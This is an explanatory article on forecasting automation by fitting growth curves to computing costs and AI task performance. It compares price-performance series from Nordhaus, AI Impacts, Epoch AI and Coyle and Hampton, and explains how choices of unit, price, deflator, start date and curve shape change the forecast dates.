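# Fitting growth curves to computing costs and productivity to forecast automation

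## What these forecasts extrapolate and what they need

Growth-curve forecasting is one way to estimate when machines will be able to do work that people do now. An analyst picks a quantity that has grown for a long time, fits a curve to its past values, extends the curve and notes when it crosses a chosen level. The quantity might be the computing speed that a dollar buys, the output of the world economy, or the length of the tasks that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can complete. The level stands for an ability, such as having enough computing power to match a human brain or succeeding at tasks that take a skilled person a month. Since the 1970s, researchers have used this method to predict when machines will reach human level.

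The procedure leaves a lot to the forecaster's judgement. Several of these quantities appear to have grown faster than exponentially for long stretches, and a forecaster who extends that pattern gets a much earlier date than one who assumes a constant growth rate. The forecaster also has to explain why reaching the chosen level would affect anyone's job.

### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic scales

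A quantity's growth rate is its proportional change per unit of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. For a steady, continuously compounded growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by g, so a quantity growing at 35 percent a year doubles about every two years. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant and superexponential when it shrinks.

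Two hypothetical quantities both start at 1 and take two years to double for the first time. One keeps doubling every two years. For the other, each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the one before (2 years, then 1.8, then 1.62), so its doubling ratio is 0.9.

| Size reached | Years needed, constant doubling time | Years needed, shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
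| 16 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| 1,024 | 20.0 | 13.0 |

After four doublings the gap is about a year, which the scatter in real data could easily hide. After ten doublings it is seven years. Forecasters usually have data for only the first few rows of such a table and are trying to predict the last one.

Analysts plot these series on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line and superexponential growth as a line that bends upward. On an ordinary scale, both look flat for years and then shoot up, so readers can't tell them apart by eye. A logarithmic scale also reveals slowdowns. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a logarithmic chart that shows processor clock speed falling below its straight line in 2004 while the number of transistors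 per chip stays on its own. But the scale makes errors look small, because a point that is wrong by a factor of two is only one doubling's height off the line.

### The four parts of a forecast

Any forecast of this kind has four parts: a measured series, a curve fitted to it, a threshold, and a claim that crossing the threshold makes some task automatable. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) has all four. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used data on 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 to track how much computing speed $1,000 bought, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The doubling time had fallen from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s, and he assumed the latest pace would continue. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS to match the edge and motion detection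 of the human retina. He multiplied this by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, to get a threshold of 100 million MIPS. He concluded that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s.

Moravec based his claim that ability follows hardware on his experience that programs had improved about as fast as researchers got quicker machines. Programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS. By his own account, he had little data above about 10,000 MIPS. Apart from the chess computer Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS, he had nothing to test the claim over the last factor of 10,000 up to his estimate for the human brain.

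Suppose a dollar today buys a thousandth of the computing power that a task needs, and the amount a dollar buys doubles every two years. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, so the forecast is about 20 years. A mistake in either the growth rate or the estimate of what the task needs would move that date.

| Part | Mistake | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Today's figure is four times too high | 24 years |
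| Curve | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 13 years |
| Curve | Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 32 years |
| Threshold | The task needs ten times as much computing power | 27 years |
| Claim | Suitable software arrives five years after the hardware | 25 years |
| Claim | Computing power was never the obstacle | No date |

These mistakes interact. If the doubling time is constant, a threshold ten times too low makes the forecast nearly seven years too early. On the accelerating curve the error is only about two years, because the extra doublings come at the end, when they are short. Moravec describes a similar interaction in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). Between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10 trillion to 100 trillion operations per second, but his forecast date hardly moved from 2030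 because newer data showed computing costs falling faster than he had thought. A date that changes little over several revisions may therefore be stable only because the corrections cancelled out.

The choice of years can affect a forecast as much as any single wrong data point. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the timing of AI, reports that computing power per dollar grew tenfold roughly every four years over the previous 25 years. For the most recent six to eight years, the group found tenfold growth only every 10 to 16 years, though it used somewhat different measures of speed. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would take around 12 years at the faster rate and 30 to 48 years at the slower ones.

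The thresholds in these forecasts often depend on an assumed price. Moravec asked when a brain's worth of computing would cost $1,000, because he reasoned that humanlike machines make economic sense only once they cost less than humans. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* objects that a $1,000 "brain" working 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, far below what it could earn. AI Impacts arrived at a date a bit over a decade earlier than Moravec's and attributed the difference to this price, though it admitted that it did not understand his position well. The objection looks right on the arithmetic, at least for hardware.

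Data on computing costs cannot test the claim that enough computing power would lead to human-level AI. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right, an analyst could not predict when human-level AI would arrive even with perfect data on the cost of computing.

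### Three meanings of "automatable"

Forecasters use "automation" to mean that a machine can do a task at all, that it can do the task at a competitive cost, or that firms have handed the task over. The first two are more than a decade apart in Moravec's paper. He expected the largest supercomputers to have more than enough power for a human mind within about ten years of 1998, but saw no reason why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what one person could do.

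For computer vision, economists have estimated how much of the work that AI could do would also be cost-effective to automate. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, argue that the usual measures of "exposure" to AI cannot predict the pace of automation because they measure AI's overall potential to affect an area of work. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, firms could technically automate 80 percent of computer-vision tasks, but the tasks that were also cost-effective to automate made up only 23 percent when weighted by pay. The first figure is a count of tasks, so the difference between the two has no exact meaning. The trade publication CIO Dive relays the researchers' example of a bakery that wants to inspect its ingredients by camera. Building and maintaining the system would cost far more than having workers keep inspecting them by eye.

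Much of that expense comes from fitting a system to one firm's needs, and cheaper chips only partly reduce it. The expense also varies widely with the type of work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds automation economically viable for airport-style security screening, which is simple and standardised. It finds full automation too expensive for zoologists, who also spend much of their time on visual work, because their cases vary and need expert interpretation. The paper links high rates of full automation to economies of scale, as when a supplier sells one AI service to many customers. The 23 percent figure therefore applies to a particular way of building and selling vision systems, and it could change quickly if suppliers spread the fixed costs over more buyers.

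Adoption also adds a delay. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it affects society. Language models drafted most of the report's prose, and the researchers then checked it. The researchers cite work on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. The comparison is loose because the delay in factories came from reorganising them, and a person can try a chatbot without reorganising anything.

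Survey answers depend heavily on which event the question describes. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labor. They attribute the later date partly to the need for deployment but also list the gap among the effects of question wording, so the 69-year gap should not be read as an estimate of how long firms take to adopt.

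### Tasks and occupations

A task is a single piece of work, such as reconciling an account or reading an X-ray. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Forecasts from growth curves are at best about tasks, but readers tend to take them as forecasts about occupations.

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) traces the distinction back to Autor, Levy and Murnane, who sorted tasks into routine and non-routine, cognitive and manual, and argued that machines replace people in routine tasks and complement them in the rest. Frey and Osborne later returned to whole occupations, having experts score 702 of them for "computerizability", and put 47 percent at high risk. The figure drew wide press attention and equally strong criticism of the method. Since then most researchers have started from tasks. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), for example, uses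 18,797 standardised tasks from O\*NET, a database that describes American occupations. It also allows for tasks that are only partly automated, with a category for those in which technology can take over a nontrivial share while people remain central.

Adding up the tasks a machine can do also doesn't show how far an occupation can be automated, because the order of tasks matters. If a machine can do three of a job's six steps and those three come in a row, a worker hands the work over once and takes it back once. If they alternate with human steps, someone has to prepare the machine's input and check its output three times, and the saving may vanish. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) develops a theory in which the gains from automation depend on both how tasks are arranged in a workflow and what share of them AI can do. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) concludes that a score treating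 tasks as independent will misjudge which jobs are at risk. The effect on workers also depends on which tasks are automated. The same paper cites a study of job postings in 39 countries in which automation predicted stagnant wages and job losses only when it lowered the expertise a job requires.

### From Moore's law to tests of AI systems

The best-known series in this field began as an observation about manufacturing costs. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild, reasoned that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. At any time, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50, observed that it had roughly doubled each year, and projected 65,000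 for 1975. He extrapolated from just five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then at Intel, broke down the growth in components per chip. He attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines, which left a factor of about 100 for what he called "circuit and device cleverness". He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer, but saw room for at most another factor of four from cleverness, so he forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This argument is better than extending a line because it gives a reason for the slope to change. Both versions of Moore's law describe the number of components on a chip, so any conclusion about thinking machines needs further steps.

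Moravec took those steps in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He judged the machines in AI laboratories a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at seeing and hearing, and thought that electronics could close the gap in ten years. In 2004 he recalled that closing it that fast would have taken an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which nobody funded. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at around 1 MIPS until about 1990. His forecast for electronics was more accurate than his assumption about funding, and from the mid-1980s he instead forecast when cheap machines would be fast enough.

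In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the mathematician Ray Solomonoff guessed that hardware with a brain's computing power cost ten million dollars and that the price would halve every four years, falling to several hundred thousand dollars in twenty years. In an afterthought, he allowed that his starting cost might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which at that rate of decline means a delay of six to 13 years. He worried more about the software, because he thought the necessary general theory of problem solving could be anywhere from one to 50 years away. He also worked out what would happen once artificial computer scientists sped up the fall in costs, and his equations reached infinity at a finite date (a finite-time singularity). He took this as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he still thought the research community would likely have grown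 a hundredfold by then.

In the late 1990s the economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to world output, which he described as a sequence of exponential growth modes, and Ray Kurzweil popularised faster-than-exponential curves for computing. Since 2025 much of the attention has moved to how well AI systems perform tasks. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's December 2025 estimate of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was above the exponential trend. A forecaster who extends this series does not have to infer ability from hardware, because the tests measure ability directly, but does have to show that the test tasks resemble paid work.

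## Building a series of computing costs

Hardware-based forecasts start with price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Nobody observes this quantity directly, so an analyst has to decide what counts as computing, which price to use, how to correct for inflation, when to start the series and which machines to include. Researchers have made these choices differently, and their estimates of how long price-performance has taken to double since 2000 range from just over one year to more than 20.

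### The unit of computing

The longest series is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), for which the Yale economist Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He gave a score of 1 to a person working by hand who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. On this scale, the VAX 11/780 computer, which the industry conventionally rates at 1 MIPS, scores about 150 million.

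No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus chained several together. He compared the earliest machines by how fast they add. For later ones he used formulas that combine several features of a machine, and for recent ones he used benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of programs. One of the formulas comes from Moravec:

computing power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

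The numerator estimates how much information each operation delivers, where word length is the number of binary digits (bits) the machine handles at once. The denominator is the average time per operation if the machine does seven additions for every multiplication, so a different mix would give the same machine a different score.

Errors could build up along a chain like this, so Nordhaus checked the index with a direct comparison. He had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, and compared its speed with that of hand calculation. The Dell was 470 billion times faster, compared with 410 billion in the chained index. The two figures are close given the number of links, though the check covers only arithmetic. He thought the index was more likely to understate progress than overstate it, because recent benchmarks include tasks that no earlier machine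 could have attempted.

Over short periods, the choice of benchmark makes a larger difference. Nordhaus compared two sets of tests on the same 30 personal computers, released over 11 months in 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar doubled every 1.8 years on one set and every 2.9 years on the other. Eleven months is too short to estimate either rate precisely. Nordhaus asked the publishers why the rates differed but got no explanation.

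Older series mostly count instructions, while series for scientific computing and AI count floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a fractional part. AI Impacts cites an analysis by Sandberg and Bostrom that measured one collection of machines in both units. Instructions per dollar doubled every 1.7 years (tenfold every 5.6 years), and floating-point operations per dollar doubled every 2.3 years (tenfold every 7.7 years).

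The measured fall in computing costs also depends on whether performance means finishing one job quickly or finishing many jobs per hour (throughput). Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to central processing units (CPUs), the main chips in ordinary computers, from 2000 to 2022. Manufacturers had by then begun putting several processors, or cores, on each chip, which helps with many jobs at once but much less with a single one. For calculations on whole numbers between 2005 and 2015, they found that the cost of computing halved every 2.8 years when measured by throughput and every 4.8 years when measured by the time to finish one task.

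A mistake in the unit can also spoil a forecast, even though it multiplies every value by the same factor and so leaves the growth rate unchanged. AI Impacts noticed that the values on the vertical axis of a chart in a 2001 version of Nordhaus's study differed from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude. If price-performance grows tenfold every five years, a forecaster who compared the mislabelled values with an independent estimate of the brain's computing power would get a date that was wrong by about 35 years.

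### Precision and type of operation

On the chips that run AI, a "floating-point operation" can mean an operation on 32-bit, 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact but lets the chip do more operations per second. AI developers have been moving to shorter formats because their models still work with less exact numbers.

Take Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post, lists it at $30,603, with 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* therefore gives the same chip two values:

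| Unit | Trillion operations per second | Trillion operations per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,979 | 65 |
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 129 |

An analyst who records the performance of older chips at 16-bit precision and newer ones at 8-bit adds a doubling that doesn't come from any change in the hardware's price or design. If price-performance actually doubled twice in five years, the analyst would count three doublings and report a doubling time of 1.7 years instead of 2.5.

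A developer whose model works equally well at 8 bits does gain from the lower precision. Unlike ordinary hardware progress, though, this gain is limited, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Extending a trend that includes these halvings assumes that they can continue.

The post's figures also mix different kinds of operation. Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is matrix multiplication, and AI chips have special circuits for it that are far faster than their general-purpose ones. Manufacturers may also quote a "sparse" speed, which is twice the "dense" speed but applies only when half the numbers in certain positions are zero and the chip can skip them. A commenter on the post pointed out that the H100 figures appeared to be sparse matrix speeds, while the figure for the RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming card, was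 the speed of the general-purpose circuits.

The correction raises the gaming card's speed from 83 trillion operations per second to 1,321 trillion, its sparse 8-bit matrix speed. This takes the card from less than half of the H100's 8-bit performance per dollar to more than six times as much. The commenter put the H100's general-purpose speed at 51 or 67 trillion operations per second, depending on the version. Its sparse 8-bit speed is about 60 to 80 times higher, a difference equal to about 15 years of growth at a doubling time of 2.5 years.

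These choices change measured growth as well as rankings. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) tracks the price of computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and that developers use to train most AI models. The price fell tenfold every 17 years for 32-bit operations, every ten years for 16-bit operations, and every five years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step. The doubling times for computing per dollar are therefore about 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years.

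Under "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, GPU performance grows 25-fold every five years, doubling about every 1.1 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises the law for covering only a few recent chip designs and for mixing precisions from 16 bits down to 4.

Two remedies are in use. One, used in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), is to plot every chip's theoretical peak performance at 32 bits. This keeps the unit constant but misses most of the improvements manufacturers have made for AI. According to hardware data from the research institute Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra reaches 80 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, only a fifth more than the H200 of a year earlier.

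For its newest series, Epoch AI instead multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format. The H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits give the same total, so the spurious doubling disappears. In this unit, the GB300, the product built on Blackwell Ultra, delivers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. The method adopts the convention that one 16-bit operation is worth two 8-bit ones, but a developer whose model needs 16 bits, or runs just as well on 8, would weigh them differently.

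These speeds all come from specification sheets. The share of that speed a real program reaches depends on memory, the links between chips and software quality. Epoch AI warns that performance per dollar on a given workload can differ substantially from the figure based on specifications.

### The price

Nordhaus priced whole computers. In late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809; the rest paid for disk drives, software, assembly and other items. He calculated that if computing made up all of a machine's value in 1965 but only a quarter in 2005, excluding everything else would raise the annual fall in price over the four decades from 45 to 48 percent. The effect is small over so long a period, but it means that Coyle and Hampton, who priced the chip alone, cannot simply attach their series to the end of his. They say the two are not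 directly comparable.

Nordhaus also converted the purchase price into a cost of use. He assumed a real interest rate of 10 percent a year, depreciation of 10 percent a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating costs. A $1,000 computer then has a capital cost of $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour. For a data centre that ran the same machine around the clock, the capital cost would be about 2.3 cents an hour. If the same assumptions are applied to every machine, the choice of assumptions hardly affects the growth rate, but it does change the level of costs, which determines when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker.

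Recent GPU cost series mostly use the card's purchase price. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*, a database of over 180 AI chips, takes speeds from manufacturers' datasheets and launch prices from news coverage and price archives. Our World in Data, which builds on Epoch's data, leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

A chip's launch price can differ from what buyers pay later. Epoch AI's newest series lowers the price of the H100 from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The lower price and inflation together raise the chip's performance per constant dollar by 25 percent between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, although its specification never changed. The series uses a single price for each of the other chips, so it omits any later discounts on them.

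Chip prices also include the seller's profit. Epoch AI uses market prices for Nvidia's chips, which carry a high margin. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their own chips for internal use and cloud rental, so Epoch uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. By the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's GB300 has 2.3 times. Nvidia's margin explains an unknown part of that gap. If spending moved from Nvidia to Google, the series would rise even if neither company's chips improved.

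Many users rent. Coyle and Hampton tracked the hourly price of two popular types of Amazon cloud server in the UK, adjusted for the performance of the hardware underneath. The price fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, and has fallen more slowly since the middle of that decade. Rental prices come closest to what a firm pays to run a task, but they follow competition as well as technology. (The price of reaching a given benchmark score with a language model has fallen much faster than any hardware price, by five to ten times a year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), because it also reflects better software.)

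### The deflator

Nordhaus found that between hand calculation in 1850 and the computers of 2006, the cost of computing fell by a factor of about 7 trillion relative to the general price level and 73 trillion relative to wages. The fall relative to wages was larger because wages rose faster than prices. The corresponding doubling times are close, at 3.6 and 3.4 years, but over a century and a half the difference compounds to a factor of ten.

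The wage comparison is more useful for automation because an employer chooses between a machine and a worker. Nordhaus preferred it partly for that reason. He also noted that the general price level includes the price of computers, so dividing computer prices by it partly divides them by themselves.

The deflator matters much less over a few years. Epoch AI's newest series grows 49 percent a year when corrected for consumer prices, a doubling time of 1.7 years, and 45 percent a year without the correction, a doubling time of 1.9 years.

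Official price indexes for computers and chips are easier to misuse, because they look like ready-made series of computing costs. Statisticians adjust them for quality, but often by valuing features such as memory and disk size, whereas Nordhaus measured how quickly a machine completed a task. His computing prices fell almost twice as fast in the 1990s and early 2000s as the US producer price index for personal computers. Coyle and Hampton found a wider gap for chips. Between 2000 and 2005, their average CPU price-performance doubled every 1.5 years, while the official semiconductor index implies a doubling time of about 11.5 years. After 2015, the two rates were about the same.

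### The start date

Nordhaus's estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the starting year. From 1850 to 2006, price-performance doubled every 3.6 years on average. An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), started from 1900 and found growth of 30 to 35 percent a year, a doubling time of about 2.5 years. Starting from 1945, his later decade-by-decade rates give an average doubling time of about 1.5 years.

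The reason is a sharp break around the Second World War. Before 1945 the price of computing fell by less than 1 percent a year in his regression, which is statistically indistinguishable from no fall at all. A test for the most likely year of the break picked 1944, though the data could not clearly separate it from neighbouring years. Progress after the war was fast but uneven:

| Start of period | Doubling time in years |
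|---|---|
| 1945 | 1.5 |
| 1955 | 1.6 |
| 1965 | 1.9 |
| 1975 | 3.2 |
| 1985 | 0.9 |
| 1995 | 1.1 |

A series that begins in 1975 shows a dramatic acceleration, while one that runs from 1945 to 1985 shows a steady slowdown. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period and left it as an open question.

The pre-war points that make the long series appear to accelerate so strongly are also the least reliable. Nordhaus and a colleague found 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for 12. Estimates for the same machine differed by up to a factor of three. The speed of an abacus also depends on the user's skill. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion abacus user beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator, and the result implies that the champion was about four and a half times as fast as someone calculating by hand. Japanese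 licensing exams from the 1950s suggest that a user at the lowest grade was only about 10 percent faster than someone calculating by hand.

GPU series have a similar cutoff. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022) excludes chips from before 2006 because most of their data sheets gave no floating-point speed and the chips predated the tools that let programmers use GPUs for general computing. Excluding them makes the remaining data more consistent but leaves a series only 15 years long.

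The dates at which an analyst allows the growth rate to change also affect the results. Coyle and Hampton allowed changes in 2005 and 2015. They chose 2005 for a technical reason. Until about 2004, engineers could fit more, smaller transistors into the same area without using more power (a relationship called Dennard scaling), and clock speeds stalled when this ended. They chose 2015 mainly to space the dates evenly, so their data show slower progress after 2015 than before it but don't establish that the slowdown began that year.

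In Coyle and Hampton's price figures, the fall in computing costs slowed after 2005, although they conclude that it has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier". Their conclusion fits CPU throughput, which kept improving at about the same pace until 2015. In the price figures, however, the average doubling time for CPUs rose from 1.5 years in 2000–2005 to 3.4 years in 2005–2015, and the slowdown after 2005 was statistically significant on three of their four benchmarks. After 2015 the average reached about 21 years, because one of the four showed costs rising.

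### Which machines to keep

A series can include every machine on sale, include only the best ones, or weight machines by how much buyers spend on them. The choice affects the measured growth rate. In Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. It doubled every 2.95 years for the best GPU of each month and every 2.07 years for 26 models that AI researchers commonly used. Epoch's researchers suspected that this last rate was faster because laboratories had moved to better chips as their budgets grew, and they regarded the rate for all GPUs as the more reliable guide to hardware progress.

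A record series is more selective than a monthly best because it keeps only the machines that beat every earlier one. A firm that wants to automate a task can buy the best-value machine and ignore the rest, so the frontier is more relevant to a forecast than the average product. The analyst can also build the series without sales figures or a complete catalogue.

Keeping only record-setting machines biases the series toward errors that make machines look too cheap. If a mistake makes a machine look too expensive, it usually fails to set a record and is left out, but if a mistake or a clearance sale makes it look too cheap, it sets a record. Suppose price-performance doubles every 2.5 years and someone records a card at half its normal price. That point sits one doubling above the trend, and no normally priced card will beat it for another 2.5 years. It makes growth look too fast if it falls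 near the end of the series and too slow if it falls near the beginning. A missing record machine also distorts the series, which stays flat and then jumps at the next record, and the jump can be mistaken for an acceleration.

AI Impacts found a doubtful price in a Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware capable of a billion floating-point operations per second. The listed price fell by 5.7 orders of magnitude between 1997 and 2015, halving about every 11 months. But AI Impacts could not confirm the 2015 price in half an hour of checking, and it was less than a tenth of any other price they could find. If the true price was ten times higher, the halving time would be about 14 months. The list also had only two entries from before 1990.

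Record series contain few data points, even when all the prices are correct. Epoch AI objected that the fastest of AI Impacts' GPU trends, the one for combined multiply-and-add operations, was based on only nine. Missing prices also reduce the number of data points. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* left out many machines because Wikipedia listed no price for them. To check the effect of missing prices, Epoch AI looked at speed alone in 1,848 GPUs. Those with known prices tended to be faster, but the growth rate was much the same.

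Weighting by spending measures how much performance the average dollar buys. Epoch AI's newest series does this for 24 AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, dividing the total performance of all chips sold by their total price. At the end of 2025 the average was about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, while the best chip offered 3.6 trillion. The average includes chips with poor value, such as Nvidia's H20, which had about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for a tenth of spending in early 2025.

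This average changes when buyers switch products. It grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then at a rate close to doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over most spending. The overall rate of 49 percent a year comes from fitting a straight line to 12 quarters that include both the slow growth and the surge, so it is a weak basis for forecasting the next three years. Two years earlier, Rahman (2024) estimated a rate of around 30 percent for Epoch AI in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. Because the newer figure covers only the years since 2023 and weights chips by spending, the rise from 30 to 49 percent is not evidence that hardware progress sped up.

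Without sales data, an analyst has to guess the weights. Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs under several assumptions. After 2015, price-performance doubled every 16 years if GPUs reached 5 percent of computing by the end of the series, and every 3.6 years if they reached 50 percent.

### The rates compared

The published growth rates are not directly comparable because Nordhaus used natural logarithms, while Coyle and Hampton used base-10 logarithms but labelled the results as percentages. Their "8 percent" annual decline in the cost of GPU computing means that performance per dollar grew about 21 percent a year. The table converts all the rates to doubling times.

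| Series | Period | Unit and price | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1850–2006 | Chained tasks, cost of use | 3.6 |
| Nordhaus | 1945–1980 | Chained tasks, cost of use | 1.9 |
| Nordhaus | 1980–2006 | Chained tasks, cost of use | 1.1 |
| AI Impacts | Since the 1940s | Instructions | 1.5 |
| AI Impacts | Since the 1940s | Floating-point operations | 2.3 |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2000–2005 | Average of four benchmarks, chip price | 1.5 |
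| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2005–2015 | Average of four benchmarks, chip price | 3.4 |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2015–2022 | Average of four benchmarks, chip price | 21 |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 2006–2015 | 32-bit operations, card price | 2.1 |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 2015–2022 | 32-bit operations, card price | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations, card price | 2.5 |
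| Epoch AI, best GPU each month | 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations, card price | 3.0 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations, weighted by spending | 1.7 |

Some of these series share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent series would be. Much of Nordhaus's early data came from Moravec, as did most of the data that Koh and Magee compiled and that Muehlhauser and Rieber later extended. AI Impacts found that both lines of work gave tenfold growth about every five years since the 1940s, but part of that comparison was between two copies of Moravec's data.

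The last few rows also don't form a continuous history, because their methods differ. GPU doubling times appear to lengthen to 3.7 years and then drop to 1.7, but the first figure counts 32-bit operations and averages over all models, while the second counts bit-operations and averages over all spending. Finding out whether progress sped up would require recalculating the figures for older chips by the newer method, but Epoch AI starts in 2023 because its earlier sales data are sparse.

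The GPU rows for 2006 to 2022 come from the same 470 chips. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the data on a logarithmic scale and found a doubling time of 2.5 years. Coyle and Hampton allowed the slope to change in 2015 and found doubling times of 2.1 years before the change and 3.7 years after it, with a 95 percent interval of about 2.7 to 6 years for the later figure. A thousandfold improvement would take 25 years at Epoch AI's rate and 37 years at Coyle and Hampton's post-2015 rate.

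## Choosing among growth curves

Epoch AI and Coyle and Hampton both fitted exponential curves to their chip data, using either one growth rate or two. A forecaster who suspects that the growth rate itself keeps rising has many more formulas to choose from. The blogger titotal points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that infinitely many curves count as "superexponential".

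### Five formulas

Most forecasts use one of five curves. In the table, y is the quantity, t is time, ln is the natural logarithm, and the other letters are constants that the forecaster estimates or assumes. The last column describes the doubling time implied by the growth rate at each moment.

| Curve | Formula | On a logarithmic scale | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = y₀e^(gt) | Straight line | Constant |
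| Piecewise exponential | ln y = a + bt until a break, then slope b + c | Straight lines joined at an angle | Changes only at the break |
| Double exponential | ln y = ζ + e^(η + θt) | Bends upward | Falls by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ), with λ below 0 | Bends upward until it is vertical | Falls by the same amount each year, to zero |
| Saturating (logistic) | y = K/(1 + e^(−g(t − m))) | Straight at first, then flattens at K | Lengthens without limit |

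The first four formulas follow *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011), which compared them on long time series for data storage, data transmission and computing speed.

The double exponential and the hyperbola both accelerate, but their doubling times fall differently. Suppose the doubling time starts at four years. If it falls by 10 percent a year, as in a double exponential, it is 3.6 years after one year and 3.24 after two, and it never reaches zero. If it falls by 0.4 years every year, as in a hyperbola, it reaches zero in year ten. The hyperbolic formula then divides by zero and y becomes infinite, which is the finite-time singularity.

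The hyperbolic formula belongs to a family whose shape depends on one constant, λ (lambda). When λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic, and the singularity falls at t = −(α + 1/λ)/β. As λ approaches zero, the formula approaches an exponential. When λ is positive, y grows as a power of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last but y never levels off. An analyst who fits this family can therefore estimate from the data whether growth is accelerating or slowing, but only along the paths the family contains.

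Other accelerating curves are easy to construct. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a quantity that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, the quantity would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than any exponential but slower than a double exponential, and it has no singularity.

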